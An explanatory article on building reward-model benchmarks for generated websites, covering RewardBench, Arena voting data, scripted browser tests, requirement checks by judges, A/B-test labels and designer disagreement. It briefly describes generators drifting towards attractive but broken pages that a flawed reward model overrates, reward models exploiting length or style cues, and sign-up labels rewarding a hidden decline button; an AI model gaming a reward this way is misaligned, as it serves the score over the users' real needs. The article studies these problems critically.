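# Building reward-model benchmarks for web development and interface design

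## What a reward-model benchmark is, and what a generated website asks of one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs. Developers use the scores to pick good outputs from a batch or as a training signal for a language model. A reward-model benchmark is a fixed collection of outputs that people have already judged against each other, and it measures how often a reward model's scores agree with those judgments. The judgments, which the benchmark treats as correct, are called ground-truth labels.

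Most of these benchmarks cover text, such as chat answers, solutions to mathematics problems and short functions. Language models now also write whole websites and applications from a sentence or two of instruction, and training them to do this well requires reward models that can score a website. Labels for websites are harder to collect because a website has to run, do what the user asked, be easy to use and look decent, and two competent people can agree that a page works but disagree about whether it looks good.

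### What a reward model does in training

Developers usually make a reward model by copying a language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that returns a single number. They then train the copy on comparisons in which people chose the better of two outputs (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*).

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning. The generator (the model in training) receives a prompt and produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Over many rounds, the generator drifts towards outputs that score highly, whether or not they deserve to. If the reward model overrates attractive pages whose buttons don't work, the generator will learn to produce them.

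Best-of-N sampling leaves the generator unchanged. As *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a developer generates N outputs for one prompt, scores each, and uses the one with the highest score. The paper's experiments used N = 16. A developer can also keep the highest-scoring outputs as training data for a later model, a method called rejection sampling.

A judge is a general-purpose language model that does the same job without the special training. It receives the prompt, the outputs and written instructions, and replies with a rating or a choice. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers both kinds, calls trained reward models "discriminative" and prompted judges "generative". A trained reward model scores each output separately, so comparing two outputs only requires subtracting their scores. A judge often receives the outputs together,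 and its answer may then depend on the wording of the instructions or on which output comes first. *RewardBench 2* tried asking judges to choose the best of four outputs and to rate each output alone, and reported the results from whichever method worked better for each judge. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles the four responses before the judge gets them and averages the result over three runs.

### Pairs, accuracy and the Bradley-Terry model

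The basic unit of a reward-model benchmark is the preference pair. For websites, a pair consists of two candidates for the same prompt and a label that marks one as better or the two as tied. A candidate is one generated website, application or interface, including both its code and the running version.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the reward model's choice matches the label. If the model scores the better candidate higher on 300 of 400 pairs, its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

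Behind the scores there is usually a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that one output beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of A and B. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the probability that a person prefers A is e³/(e³ + e²) = e/(e + 1), or about 73%. With a gap of 2 it is about 88%, and with no gap it is 50%. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, and a developer can't tell from a score of 3 alone whether a website is any good.

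Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that fit the labelled pairs. For each pair the penalty is log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), and training adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty small. The penalty is about 0.31 when the chosen output scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, and it is largest when the model confidently prefers the rejected output.

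Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. A reward model that scores the better website 0.01 higher than the other gets the same credit as one that scores it 5 higher. The metric also doesn't handle ties naturally, since two computed scores are hardly ever exactly equal.

### RewardBench and its successor

Later benchmarks follow the pattern of RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI and its partners published in March 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) credits it as the first benchmark of its kind. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the prompt right if it gives the chosen one the higher score.

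RewardBench differs from earlier test sets in how its pairs were chosen. The earlier sets were left over from human preference data, and Lambert and colleagues note that annotators disagreed so often that accuracy on them could not rise much above 60 to 70%. (Researchers usually report such disagreement as chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would give.) RewardBench therefore relies mostly on pairs where one response is worse for a verifiable reason, such as a wrong fact or a bug, and a good reward model should get these pairs right every time. Its programming section pairs correct code with buggy code for 164 tasks in each of six languages.

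By 2025 the leading reward models scored too high on the original RewardBench, so Malik and colleagues changed the format. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and in all but one domain each prompt comes with one chosen response and three rejected ones. The reward model has to score the chosen response above all three, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25% and leaves more room between guessing and a strong model's score. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased queries written by humans, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from existing tests. Models score roughly 20 points lower than on the original, probably in part because the chosen response has to beat more alternatives. *RMB* uses both ordinary pairs and a similar list format. On that benchmark, GPT-4o as a judge was right on 81.5% of the pairs about helpfulness but only 63.9% of the lists,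 where it had to place one winner above several losers.

The special domain, Ties, may be the most relevant part for websites. Its questions have many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the differences among the right answers small. A request for a bakery's landing page is much more like the rainbow question than an arithmetic problem, because dozens of quite different pages would be fine and a reward model would have no basis for strongly preferring one of them. Ties is also awkward to fit into a test that only asks for the best answer. *Beyond Rubrics*, which still used RewardBench 2 in June 2026, left out the 102 Ties cases.

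Results have varied on whether trained reward models or judges do better on such tests. In *RMB*, GPT-4o came first overall and the best trained reward model came third. On RewardBench 2, a trained model with only 8 billion parameters led with 84.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% as a judge. All of these models are old now, and the order may well have changed again.

### What a candidate website consists of

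A chat answer is text, so a reward model that reads the text has seen all of it. A generated website consists of source code, the page a browser renders from it, and the way that page responds to a user. For example, one of the sample prompts from WebDev Arena, a public site where people compare generated web applications, asks for a simple chess game. The generator returns one or more source files, with HTML for the structure of the page, CSS for its appearance, and JavaScript or the related language TypeScript for its behaviour. Often a browser cannot use those files until a build step has fetched the libraries the code relies on, translated the code into a form that browsers accept, and started a small server. The browser then renders a page with a board and pieces on it, but somebody has to try moving a piece to find out whether the game works.

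Each layer can fail while the one before it looks fine. Arena (formerly LMArena), which runs WebDev Arena, found that some generators imported libraries that do not exist and some wrote code that did not compile. In other cases the page appeared but mishandled its state, the record of things like whose turn it is in a game. A reward model given only the code has to predict whether it will build, and one given only a screenshot cannot determine whether a chess game on the page can be played.

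The set-up in which a candidate runs also affects what generators produce. WebDev Arena asked them to reply in fixed fields for the code, any extra packages, the command to install them and the server port. It ran each application in its own lightweight virtual machine, inside a project built on Next.js, a framework for React websites. The instructions required a single file, styling with the Tailwind toolkit, and grey boxes in place of images. In a blog post titled *WebDev Arena*, Simon Willison remarked that the result was really a React, TypeScript and Tailwind benchmark. When Arena let generators answer freely instead of in fixed fields, every one it tested gained between 13 and 89 points on the leaderboard's scale.

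Arena lists the restriction to a single file and a single framework among its limitations. A reward-model benchmark built from these votes therefore consists of pairs of one-file React applications with few real pictures. A high score on such pairs is weak evidence that a reward model can judge a photographer's portfolio or a project with forty files.

### How WebDev Arena and Code Arena collect votes

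Most preference datasets for generated websites derive from WebDev Arena or its successor. On WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024, a user typed a prompt and two randomly chosen models each built an application. The site showed the results side by side without the models' names, which LMArena says was meant to reduce bias. The user tried both applications, then voted for one, declared a tie, or called both bad.

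About 26% of the votes were ties, compared with 35% on the company's chat arena. But "both bad" made up 18% of all votes. If those count among the ties, as Arena's account implies, only about 8% of votes were ties between two websites that the user found equally acceptable. The other ties mostly reflect broken pages. A pair of broken pages is a poor test item for reward models and should not be grouped with a pair of good ones.

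The prompts were also uneven. Website design was the largest category at 15.3%, followed by games (12.1%) and clones of existing sites (11.6%). Many users clicked a sample prompt on the front page, and when Arena removed the duplicates, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473.

Code Arena replaced this system in November 2025 (InfoQ, 2025). Its generators work as agents that plan, create files, read them back and edit them over many steps, and the platform logs every action. Each candidate is a small project of HTML, CSS and JavaScript files instead of one component. The user watches it being built in a live preview, can ask for changes, and then compares Option A with Option B. The voting buttons appear only after the user has opened both previews, according to a help page updated in July (Arena, 2026). This prevents votes on websites the user never opened, but users can still vote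 without clicking through the menus.

Arena asks voters to weigh functionality (whether the site does what it should), usability (whether it is clear and responsive) and fidelity (whether it matches the request), as well as design and taste. But the leaderboard gives each generator a single score, so readers can't tell from it whether a generator lost because its sites looked worse or because their buttons didn't work.

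Arena started the new leaderboard from zero, without WebDev Arena's votes, on the grounds that the two systems had worked under different conditions. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes WebDev Arena as becoming part of the company's text arena, which does not match Arena's own account. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) showed 95,449 votes on 34 models on 9 January, and Arena (2026) had 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June. In July Code Arena added full-stack applications, which have databases and user accounts behind the page. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) dates the separate leaderboard for these applications to 28 July.

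### Ranking generators and testing reward models

Both arenas rank website generators. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes with one score per generator, whereas a reward model scores each output. A reward-model benchmark can use the same votes to test whether a reward model, shown the same two websites as the user, picks the one the user picked. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes another platform where users vote on generated code they can run, and introduces a benchmark of each kind. AutoCodeArena ranks generators automatically, without waiting for votes, while BigCodeReward is a reward-model benchmark that measures how closely reward models agree with the human votes.

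Individual votes therefore need to be more reliable in a reward-model benchmark than on a leaderboard. The top generator's score on the 9 January leaderboard was based on 5,730 votes, with a margin of 10 points either way, so one careless vote hardly changes it. Removing 40% of WebDev Arena's votes as duplicates caused only a few minor swaps in the ranking. In a reward-model benchmark, each vote is used as the correct answer to a test item, so a careless vote causes a correct reward model to be scored as wrong. Keeping the duplicates would also let a handful of sample prompts dominate the test.

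The two kinds of benchmark have recently begun to depend on each other. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records the launch on 30 July of AutoEval, which ranks generators with reward models built on users' votes. Arena applies the method to code as well as to text and images. It reports a high correlation and suggests using AutoEval to draw up a shortlist before a full live evaluation, which seems reasonable. But the correlation across whole generators can be high even when the reward model misjudges many single pairs, because those errors can average out, as careless votes do on a leaderboard. The errors still matter to a developer who trains on the reward model's scores, because training relies on the score of each website.

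## Why the method used for mathematics does not carry over

Single pairs in mathematics benchmarks are easy to label reliably, because each problem has a known answer that a short program can compare with the last line of a solution. Parts of this method work for websites, but supply only part of the label.

### How mathematics benchmarks make their pairs

*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether reward models notice small errors and ignore differences of style, uses the procedure in its simplest form:

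1. Take problems with known answers, in this case from an existing collection called MATH.
2. Have a language model write several solutions to each problem, with its randomness setting high enough that the solutions differ.
3. Compare the final answer of each solution with the known one, and mark the solution correct or incorrect.
4. Put a correct solution next to an incorrect one and label the correct one as better.

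Suppose the known answer is 12, and eight solutions end in 12, 12, 10, 12, 12, 14, 12 and 12. Each of the six correct solutions can be paired with either of the two incorrect ones, which gives twelve possible pairs without anyone reading the working. If all eight had ended in 12, the problem would have given no pairs.

*RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training reward models, instructs graders of mathematics to solve the problem first and let the final answer decide, however polished or long a derivation looks. This treats polish as a distraction, which doesn't work for a website because polish is part of what the user wanted.

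The comparison in step 3 is harder than it looks. The mathematics questions in RewardBench 2 came from real users and had no answer key. Malik and colleagues sampled five solutions from each of several models, took the most common final answer as the reference, and had a small language model decide which solutions matched it. Rounding, units and wordy answers complicated the matching, and the team eventually checked every item by hand. A solution can also match the reference through flawed reasoning, and according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a reward model that looks only at outcomes can't distinguish it from a sound one.

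### How a mathematics pair can give away its label

A correctly labeled pair may still be easy for reasons unrelated to whether the solutions are correct. In the original RewardBench, people wrote the correct mathematics solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. The human solutions were typically shorter and less detailed, and *AceMath* (2024) suggests that this difference may partly explain why accuracy on these pairs rose above 95%. A reward model could do well by scoring shorter solutions higher, regardless of the mathematics.

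Kim, Kang and colleagues responded with a harder test, RewardMATH, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). One reason for building it was that correct solutions in RewardBench had consistently fewer steps than incorrect ones, according to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). For each of RewardMATH's 483 problems, the reward model has to pick the correct solution, a GPT-4 rewrite, from a set that also contains nine incorrect ones. The solutions come from a pool of 14 models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). *AceMath* reports that most reward models scored about 30% or less.

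Part of that fall comes from the format, since guessing is right 10% of the time with ten solutions and 50% with two. But the format doesn't seem to explain all of it. A reward model that scored the correct solution above each incorrect one 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score it above all nine on 0.95⁹ of the problems, or about 63%. The old pairs must also have been easier, either because their style revealed which solution was correct or because GPT-4's mistakes were easy to spot.

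One remedy is to take both solutions from the same generator. *RM-Bench* used GPT-4o for both, and in its plainest version the correct mathematics solutions average 319 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the incorrect ones 321. It also has longer and more heavily formatted versions of each solution, with correct and incorrect ones again nearly equal in length, to test whether style affects the reward model's scores.

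Newer work suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues altered the inputs of an existing benchmark in ways that should not change which response is better, and the accuracy of leading reward models sometimes dropped well below chance. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of the recent gains on standard benchmarks reflect overfitting. Reward models hold up better in mathematics than in most subjects. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found them generally robust to such changes in mathematics, although RewardBench 2's problems still exposed weaknesses in some models, including the 8-billion-parameter model that led that benchmark.

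A website contains many more clues to which model generated it than a written solution does. If the better page in most pairs came from a newer generator, a reward model could score well by recognising the colours that generator often uses or the usual length of its code.

### What the procedure takes for granted

Surface features can be balanced with some care. A deeper difficulty is that the procedure relies on four things that are true of most mathematics problems:

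- A check that doesn't depend on any judge's opinion settles which solution is correct.
- Every correct solution is better than every incorrect one.
- The text of the solution contains all the evidence.
- Competent people who looked carefully would agree with the label.

### Websites have no answer key

A request for a book review page comes without a reference page, and one wouldn't help much, because a good page could differ from it in every element. The nearest substitute is a list of requirement checks, each a yes-or-no test of whether a candidate page does one thing the prompt asked for. Somebody has to use judgement to derive the list from the prompt, and a person or a model has to use judgement again to decide whether the page meets each item.

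*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows how the second step can go wrong. The benchmark tests judges on 654 pairs of websites from WebDev Arena, with new labels from expert annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each prompt, with about 30 yes-or-no criteria on average. One rubric required a row of stars to rate "Demonstration". The page had a rating row that served the same purpose but was labeled "Presentation". The instructions were to accept an equivalent feature even if the wording differed, and the human annotator accepted the row. A language-model judge and an agent (a program that operates the page with mouse and keyboard) both rejected it.

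Li and colleagues call this a failure to recognise functional equivalence. Rubrics may be partly responsible. They note that model-written rubrics for general requests can be too specific, for example by naming particular categories when the user asked only for categories. A judge that applies such a rubric literally will fail a page for omitting a category name the user never mentioned.

Judges also disagree with each other. In another case from the paper, GPT-4.1 recognised the equivalent feature, while DeepSeek-R1 and the agent UI-TARS-1.5 did not. These models all date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. But no rubric can list every acceptable form of a feature, so whoever applies it must still interpret it.

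Mathematics has a small version of this problem, since a checking program must accept both 1/2 and 0.5. A few rules and a manual check can handle it because there are only so many ways to write a number, but there is no such limit on the ways to build a rating row.

### Working pages still differ in quality

Two generators might build different to-do lists from the same prompt. Both lists let the user add, tick off and delete tasks, and both keep the tasks after a reload, so they pass every requirement check. One has tiny grey text and a delete button where a thumb will hit it by accident, while the other is clear and pleasant to use. If ten people tried both, nine or ten would choose the clear one. The mathematics rule cannot make a pair from these lists, because it only pairs a correct output with an incorrect one and both lists are correct.

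Pairs in which both pages meet all the requirements become more common as generators improve. If two generators each meet them on 80% of prompts, and their failures are independent, exactly one page passes on 32% of prompts. A rule that prefers the passing page to the failing one can use only those pairs. At 95% each, the share falls to under 10%. Mathematics benchmarks lose pairs in the same way, but this matters less because two solutions that both reach the correct answer are usually about equally good. Two working websites can differ greatly in quality, and a reward model that can't rank them is of little use for training a generator that already writes working code.

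When one page passes and the other fails, the rule labels the passing page as better, but that label may be wrong. A photographer's portfolio fails a check if its contact form accepts an invalid email address, yet most people would still prefer it to an ugly portfolio with a perfect form. A shop whose checkout button does nothing has a more serious fault, but the rule treats both faults alike.

Malik and colleagues faced this problem with text in the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". They could not say in advance whether a poor answer that obeys the instruction is better than a good answer that breaks it. So they took all four answers to a prompt from the same generator, which kept general quality about equal, and removed the instructions that damaged the answers most. A website benchmark could likewise pair pages of similar polish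 when it tests function, though it would then need other pairs to test polish.

Questions in RewardBench 2's Ties domain have many right answers, and part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. For websites, this would mean that the difference between an attractive page and a dull one, when both pass, must always count for less than the difference between passing and failing. That rule is defensible when the checkout is broken, but it is a poor one when the fault is in the contact form. Li and colleagues used a looser rule, under which annotators generally put working functions ahead of appearance unless the prompt asked for a focus on design.

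### Evidence outside the code, and honest disagreement

A mathematics solution is written out in full, so a grader can rework any doubtful step. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of faults in games that a grader can miss when reading the code. A game may compile and then freeze when the scene changes, or the player's animation may not match the movement. A record of someone using a page also improves predictions of which page users will prefer, though only by a few percentage points.

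The remaining assumption is that competent people agree. When two experts disagree about the answer to a mathematics problem, at least one has made a mistake, and they can usually find it. Li and colleagues had two expert annotators compare 100 pairs of running websites without a rubric, and the annotators agreed on only 65.0% of the pairs. Agreement was 91.3% with ties left out, which suggests that the two rarely preferred opposite pages and mostly differed over whether one page was better at all. Two designers can also disagree about how a page looks without either being wrong.

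So a website label has to come at least partly from people, and a benchmark has to report how much those people differ.

### Build checks and scripted tests

Some properties of a website have something like a final answer. The simplest is whether it builds and shows a page, which a program can record. Li and colleagues had 2,460 pairs after filtering the prompts for WebDevJudge, and their deployment checks removed 747 of them, about 30%. A few of the removed pages may have worked elsewhere, because the checks also excluded code that needed libraries missing from the team's standard set-up. The result of a build check therefore depends on the set-up as well as the page.

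Chi and colleagues use build checks directly in training. Their reward model was trained only on websites that ran, so they didn't rely on it to score failures. A website that fails to build gets a fixed score of −4.5, and one that builds but doesn't render gets −3.5. This seems sensible, since a reward model adds nothing when a program can detect the failure.

A scripted test also checks how a page behaves. It opens the page in an automated browser, clicks and types, and compares the result with what the prompt specified. *FrontendBench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has such tests for 148 tasks, from static pages to small games. One task is to build a page of financial products with a menu to filter them. The test checks that the page shows eight product cards, selects "fund" from the menu, and checks that two cards remain. Another task is to build a tool that encodes text as Base64,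 a format that uses only plain letters, digits and a few symbols. One generated page handled English correctly but returned nothing for Chinese, a fault that someone who tried only one English sentence would have missed.

The script finds the menu it has to click by an identifier in the code, so the prompt has to specify the identifiers. FrontendBench's prompts do this, and they also specify some of the visual styling. Setting the identifiers in advance avoids the problem of functional equivalence, but ordinary users don't write such prompts. The same scripts would fail most pages built from a one-sentence request, however good the pages were.

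Zhu and colleagues compared the scripts with human reviewers who had at least a year of software development experience. Reviewers gave a page 1 point if it looked sound and all its functions worked, and 0 otherwise. The scripts gave 1 point only if every test for the task passed. The two verdicts matched on 90.54% of tasks, averaged over four generators. Because this figure covers whole tasks, it doesn't measure how often a test of a single behaviour is right. It is probably also somewhat too high, because the team kept revising the prompts and tests where humans and scripts disagreed until agreement was high.

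The remaining disagreements favour some generators over others. The published pass rates imply that the scripts failed 16 pages by Gemini 2.5 Pro that reviewers had accepted, and passed only 2 that reviewers had rejected. For DeepSeek-R1, the scripts passed 13 pages that reviewers had rejected and failed 2 that they had accepted. As a result, the scripts ranked DeepSeek-R1 second of the four generators, while the reviewers ranked it last. If a benchmark used these scripts to label pairs of pages from these two generators, its labels would be biased towards DeepSeek-R1, and the overall agreement rate of 90% would not reveal this.

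*Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applies scripted tests to longer work, with 50 projects of 20 tasks each, in which later tasks build on earlier ones. Each task has about 3.6 tests on average. The team calibrates each project by looking for tests that reject good pages or let broken ones through. Any benchmark that takes labels from scripts needs a similar step, preferably with pages from several generators.

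### Requirement checks without a script

For ordinary prompts, a judge can check requirements written in plain language, such as "the player can defeat an enemy by jumping on it." Chi and colleagues built the ArenaWebdevCorrectness dataset to measure how well judges do this. It draws on 67 conversations in which users of Arena's Agent Mode asked for a game and then complained about its faults. GPT-5.6 Luna turned each complaint into a requirement. For example, a complaint that the player fell through platforms became a requirement that the player can stand on them. A human annotator then checked that each requirement made sense and that the game failed it.

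The working examples come from the same complaints. If the user later confirmed a fix or stopped mentioning the fault, the requirement became a candidate for the "working" label, and a person again checked it. The dataset has 412 requirements, 323 broken and 89 working, across 222 versions of the games. Because every requirement began as a complaint, the dataset covers faults that users noticed and cared about but has little on features that worked from the start.

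A judge that only read the code scored 77.0%, and one that also played the game scored 81.6%. Each score averages the judge's accuracy on broken requirements and its accuracy on working ones. The code-only judge was right on 63.0% of the broken requirements and 91.0% of the working ones, and the judge that played the game was right on 71.1% and 92.1%. Even the better judge missed about 29% of the broken requirements, marking them as either working or unverifiable.

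Averaging a judge's accuracy on broken requirements with its accuracy on working ones is fair here because most of the requirements are broken. A judge that called everything broken would be right on 78% of the 412 requirements, more than the two real judges, at about 69% and 76%. Its average would be only 50%.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with 502 checks on generated websites, 279 of features that worked and 223 of features that didn't. They reported precision (how often a feature worked when the judge said so) and recall (the share of working features that the judge recognised). Converted to the same terms as Chi and colleagues' results, their figures are as follows:

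| Checks | Method | Right on broken features | Right on working features | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 502 on websites (2025) | GPT-4.1 reads the code | 56% | 90% | 73% |
| 502 on websites (2025) | UI-TARS-1.5 operates the page | 81% | 70% | 76% |
| 412 on games (2026) | Judge reads the code | 63.0% | 91.0% | 77.0% |
| 412 on games (2026) | Judge also plays the game | 71.1% | 92.1% | 81.6% |

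In both datasets, the judges that only read code pass too many broken features, because they find a function that looks relevant but can't confirm that it works. Operating the page catches more of the broken features, but in 2025 UI-TARS-1.5 also wrongly failed 30% of the working ones, partly because it couldn't find or operate the controls. The newer judge rarely made that mistake. The two datasets are too different for a precise comparison over time, but within the 2026 one, stronger models judged broken requirements more accurately, from 65.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 71.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

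These error rates matter more when a builder turns checks into pairs. Suppose the better of the two 2026 judges checks one requirement on both pages, its errors are independent, and anything it can't verify counts as the wrong verdict. If one page works and the other is broken, the judge orders them correctly about 65% of the time, gives both the same verdict 32% of the time, and reverses them 2% of the time. Most of its errors here remove a pair from the benchmark without adding a false label. But if both pages are broken, the judge will call one working and the other broken 41% of the time, which adds a pair whose label has no basis. The "both bad" votes on WebDev Arena show that pairs of bad pages are common enough to worry about.

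The judges in these tests were also given the requirements. When Chi and colleagues asked judges to find the broken features without a list, the task was hard whether or not the judges played the game. A benchmark builder using requirement checks should therefore expect to need people to review the list for each prompt and confirm any failed check that decides a label.

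## Deciding what "better" means

Website labels have to come at least partly from people, so a benchmark builder has to choose whose opinion counts and what question that person answers. Builders have used the vote of the user who wrote the prompt, the verdict of experts, the majority vote of a panel, and the results of live tests on visitors. They could also follow one designer's taste, or score several criteria separately and combine the scores. Some pairs will get different labels depending on which definition is used.

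### Users, experts and panels

On WebDev Arena and Code Arena, the user who wrote the prompt casts the vote, and only that user knows what the prompt meant. Someone who asks for "a simple budget tracker" may want a bare list of expenses or may be happy with charts and categories, and an outside judge has to guess. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that arena votes come from real requests and match human preferences, but objects that the votes give no detail about what was good or bad.

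For a reward-model benchmark, the bigger problem is that only one person votes on each pair. If a user picks the page that nearly everyone else would reject, the builder can't tell whether the user had unusual taste, had a reason that the prompt didn't mention, or clicked the wrong button. Users also miss faults that don't affect them, as when a sighted user doesn't notice that a screen reader can't read the menu.

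Experts are more likely to catch such faults, and a benchmark builder can ask them a narrower question. *UI-Bench* (2025), which ranks tools that turn written requests into apps, has experts vote only on visual design. But an expert who didn't write the prompt may prefer a restrained page when the person who did, such as a children's entertainer, wanted a loud, colourful one.

With a panel, several people judge the same pair, and the label is whichever page most of them chose. The builder can then see how far they agree, which isn't possible with a single vote. When opinion is closely divided, though, the label can change from one panel to another. Suppose 60% of all designers would prefer page A. A random panel of five will choose A about 68% of the time, and two such panels will agree only 57% of the time. If 80% of designers prefer A, a panel of five will choose it 94% of the time.

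A builder can also use the labels of one named designer instead of trying to capture general opinion. This makes sense for a company with a house style and a design lead who approves every page. The benchmark would then measure whether a reward model can predict that person's approval, and a high score would be little evidence that it can predict anyone else's.

### What visitors do

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and counts how many in each group do what the company wants, such as signing up. The label comes from behaviour, so it doesn't depend on what people say they like. It also averages over many visitors who had their own reasons for being on the page.

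WiserUI-Bench (Jeon and colleagues) has 300 pairs of interfaces, each with a winner from such a test. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports how well models pick the winner from screenshots. GPT-5 was right on 89.8% of pairs when the winner came second but only 33.9% when it came first, so it mostly chose the second picture. It picked the winner in both orders on 31.1% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 26.4%. Guessing would give 25%.

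PerceptUI, a vision-language model that the team trained on human answers, averaged 74.25% over the two orders. It reportedly picked the winner in both orders on 44.3% of pairs, but if it was right on 62.1% in one order and 86.4% in the other, it must have been right in both on at least 48.5%. The average may well be sound, but the 44.3% figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Low scores on these pairs could mean that the models are poor judges, or that a screenshot doesn't show why one version won. Winning an A/B test is also a narrow kind of "better". A page can win more sign-ups by hiding the decline button, and labels based on sign-ups would train a reward model to favour that trick. A/B labels are also hard to collect for freshly generated websites, because they have no visitors. A benchmark builder would have to publish both candidates in every pair and bring enough people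 to each.

### How much designers disagree

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 designers judge the same 600 pairs of generated mobile screens, which gave 12,000 judgements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the screens in HTML, CSS and JavaScript from 100 written descriptions, with four versions, and therefore six pairs, for each description. The designers saw the description with two screens side by side and chose "A much better", "A better", "B better" or "B much better", with no option for a tie.

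Pairs of designers agreed on the better screen 62.4% of the time on average. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the chance-corrected agreement is (62.4 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.248. This matches the paper's value for Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works for any number of raters. When the comparison also included strength of preference, agreement fell to 38.6% and alpha to 0.104.

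An alpha of 0.25 is low, but the designers were far from choosing at random. They split 10–10 or 11–9 on 106 of the 600 pairs, while random choices would have produced about 298 such splits.

Designers also differed in how they used the scale. One gave the milder answers ("better" instead of "much better") on 6% of pairs and another on 99.5%. Averaging the strengths therefore gives more influence to designers who choose "much better" more often. Designers who agreed with each other more often about the winner also tended to agree more about strength, with a correlation of 0.60.

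Agreement also varied by screen type. Designers agreed most on forms, at 72.1%, followed by lists, diallers and search screens at about 66 to 68%. They agreed only 54 to 57% of the time on terms pages, cameras, media players and login screens. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.44 for forms and roughly 0.1 for the lowest group. Peng and colleagues suggest that structured screens with a clear main action produce more agreement than complex ones. This doesn't explain the low agreement on login screens, which are very simple. Perhaps designers can judge only style when every version has the same two fields and a button. Whatever the reason, a benchmark full of forms will show higher agreement than one full of media players, even with the same annotators.

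To find out why designers disagreed, the team invited them back to explain their choices on the 106 closest pairs. Thirteen took part and wrote 1,378 explanations, which GPT-5 sorted into themes. The designers often mentioned the same features but wanted opposite things from them. On one screen that offered a paid upgrade, half preferred a light theme and half a dark one. On a screen from a Bible app, half liked the decorative imagery and half preferred a plainer layout built around the task. Designers also split over whether screens should be dense or sparse, and whether they should have one prominent button or many visible features.

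### Personal models and pooled models

If designers have stable personal tastes, a model that has learned from one designer should predict that designer better than a model that has learned from everyone. Peng and colleagues tested this with UIClip, a model that scores how well a screenshot matches a description of a well-designed screen. They trained a separate copy on each designer's 360 training pairs, and another copy on all 7,200 training judgements together. They also gave general-purpose models eight similar examples with either the designer's own labels or averaged ones. The test was to predict each designer's choices on 120 other pairs:

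| Model | No labels from the dataset | Pooled labels | The designer's own labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UIClip | 55.07% | 57.45% | 60.16% |
| GPT-5 | 57.70% | 57.62% | 58.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.65% | 56.15% | 56.53% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.36% | 55.78% | 56.83% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54.82% | 54.78% | 56.20% |

Personal labels helped every model slightly. UIClip gained the most, 2.7 points, in a version also trained on how strongly the designer preferred the winning design. A personal version trained only on which design won scored 57.24%, slightly below the pooled model. The pooled UIClip was also better at predicting the exact four-level answer (41.2% against 34.4%).

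All these scores are low compared with what a model could achieve by predicting the same choice for every designer. A later analysis of the same judgements found that designers' milder choices matched the majority 66.9% of the time and their stronger ones 77.7%. Weighted by how often designers gave each kind of answer, the average is about 70%, which is how often a model would be right about individual designers if it always predicted the majority's choice. The pooled UIClip is right 57% of the time. At least for these 2025 models, failing to learn what most designers like seems to be a bigger problem than failing to learn what one designer likes.

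### Noise or taste

The later analysis, *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), has the same 400 screens, 600 pairs and agreement statistics as DesignPref, so it doesn't confirm the disagreement with a second group of people. It also describes the raters differently. In the 2025 paper, all 20 had at least a year of professional interface design experience, and the task was designed to take about 90 minutes, or 9 seconds a pair. In the 2026 paper, they range from students with one introductory course to people with design-related jobs, and they needed 2.5 to 4 hours, or 15 to 24 seconds a pair. It would be safer to call them people with some design training than professional designers.

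How to handle low agreement depends on its cause. If people disagree because they get tired, click carelessly or barely see a difference, their errors tend to cancel out, and a larger panel will give a better label. If they disagree because they like different things, a larger panel will only measure the split more precisely. With a 60/40 split, the majority label would count a reward model as wrong for predicting what 40% of people prefer.

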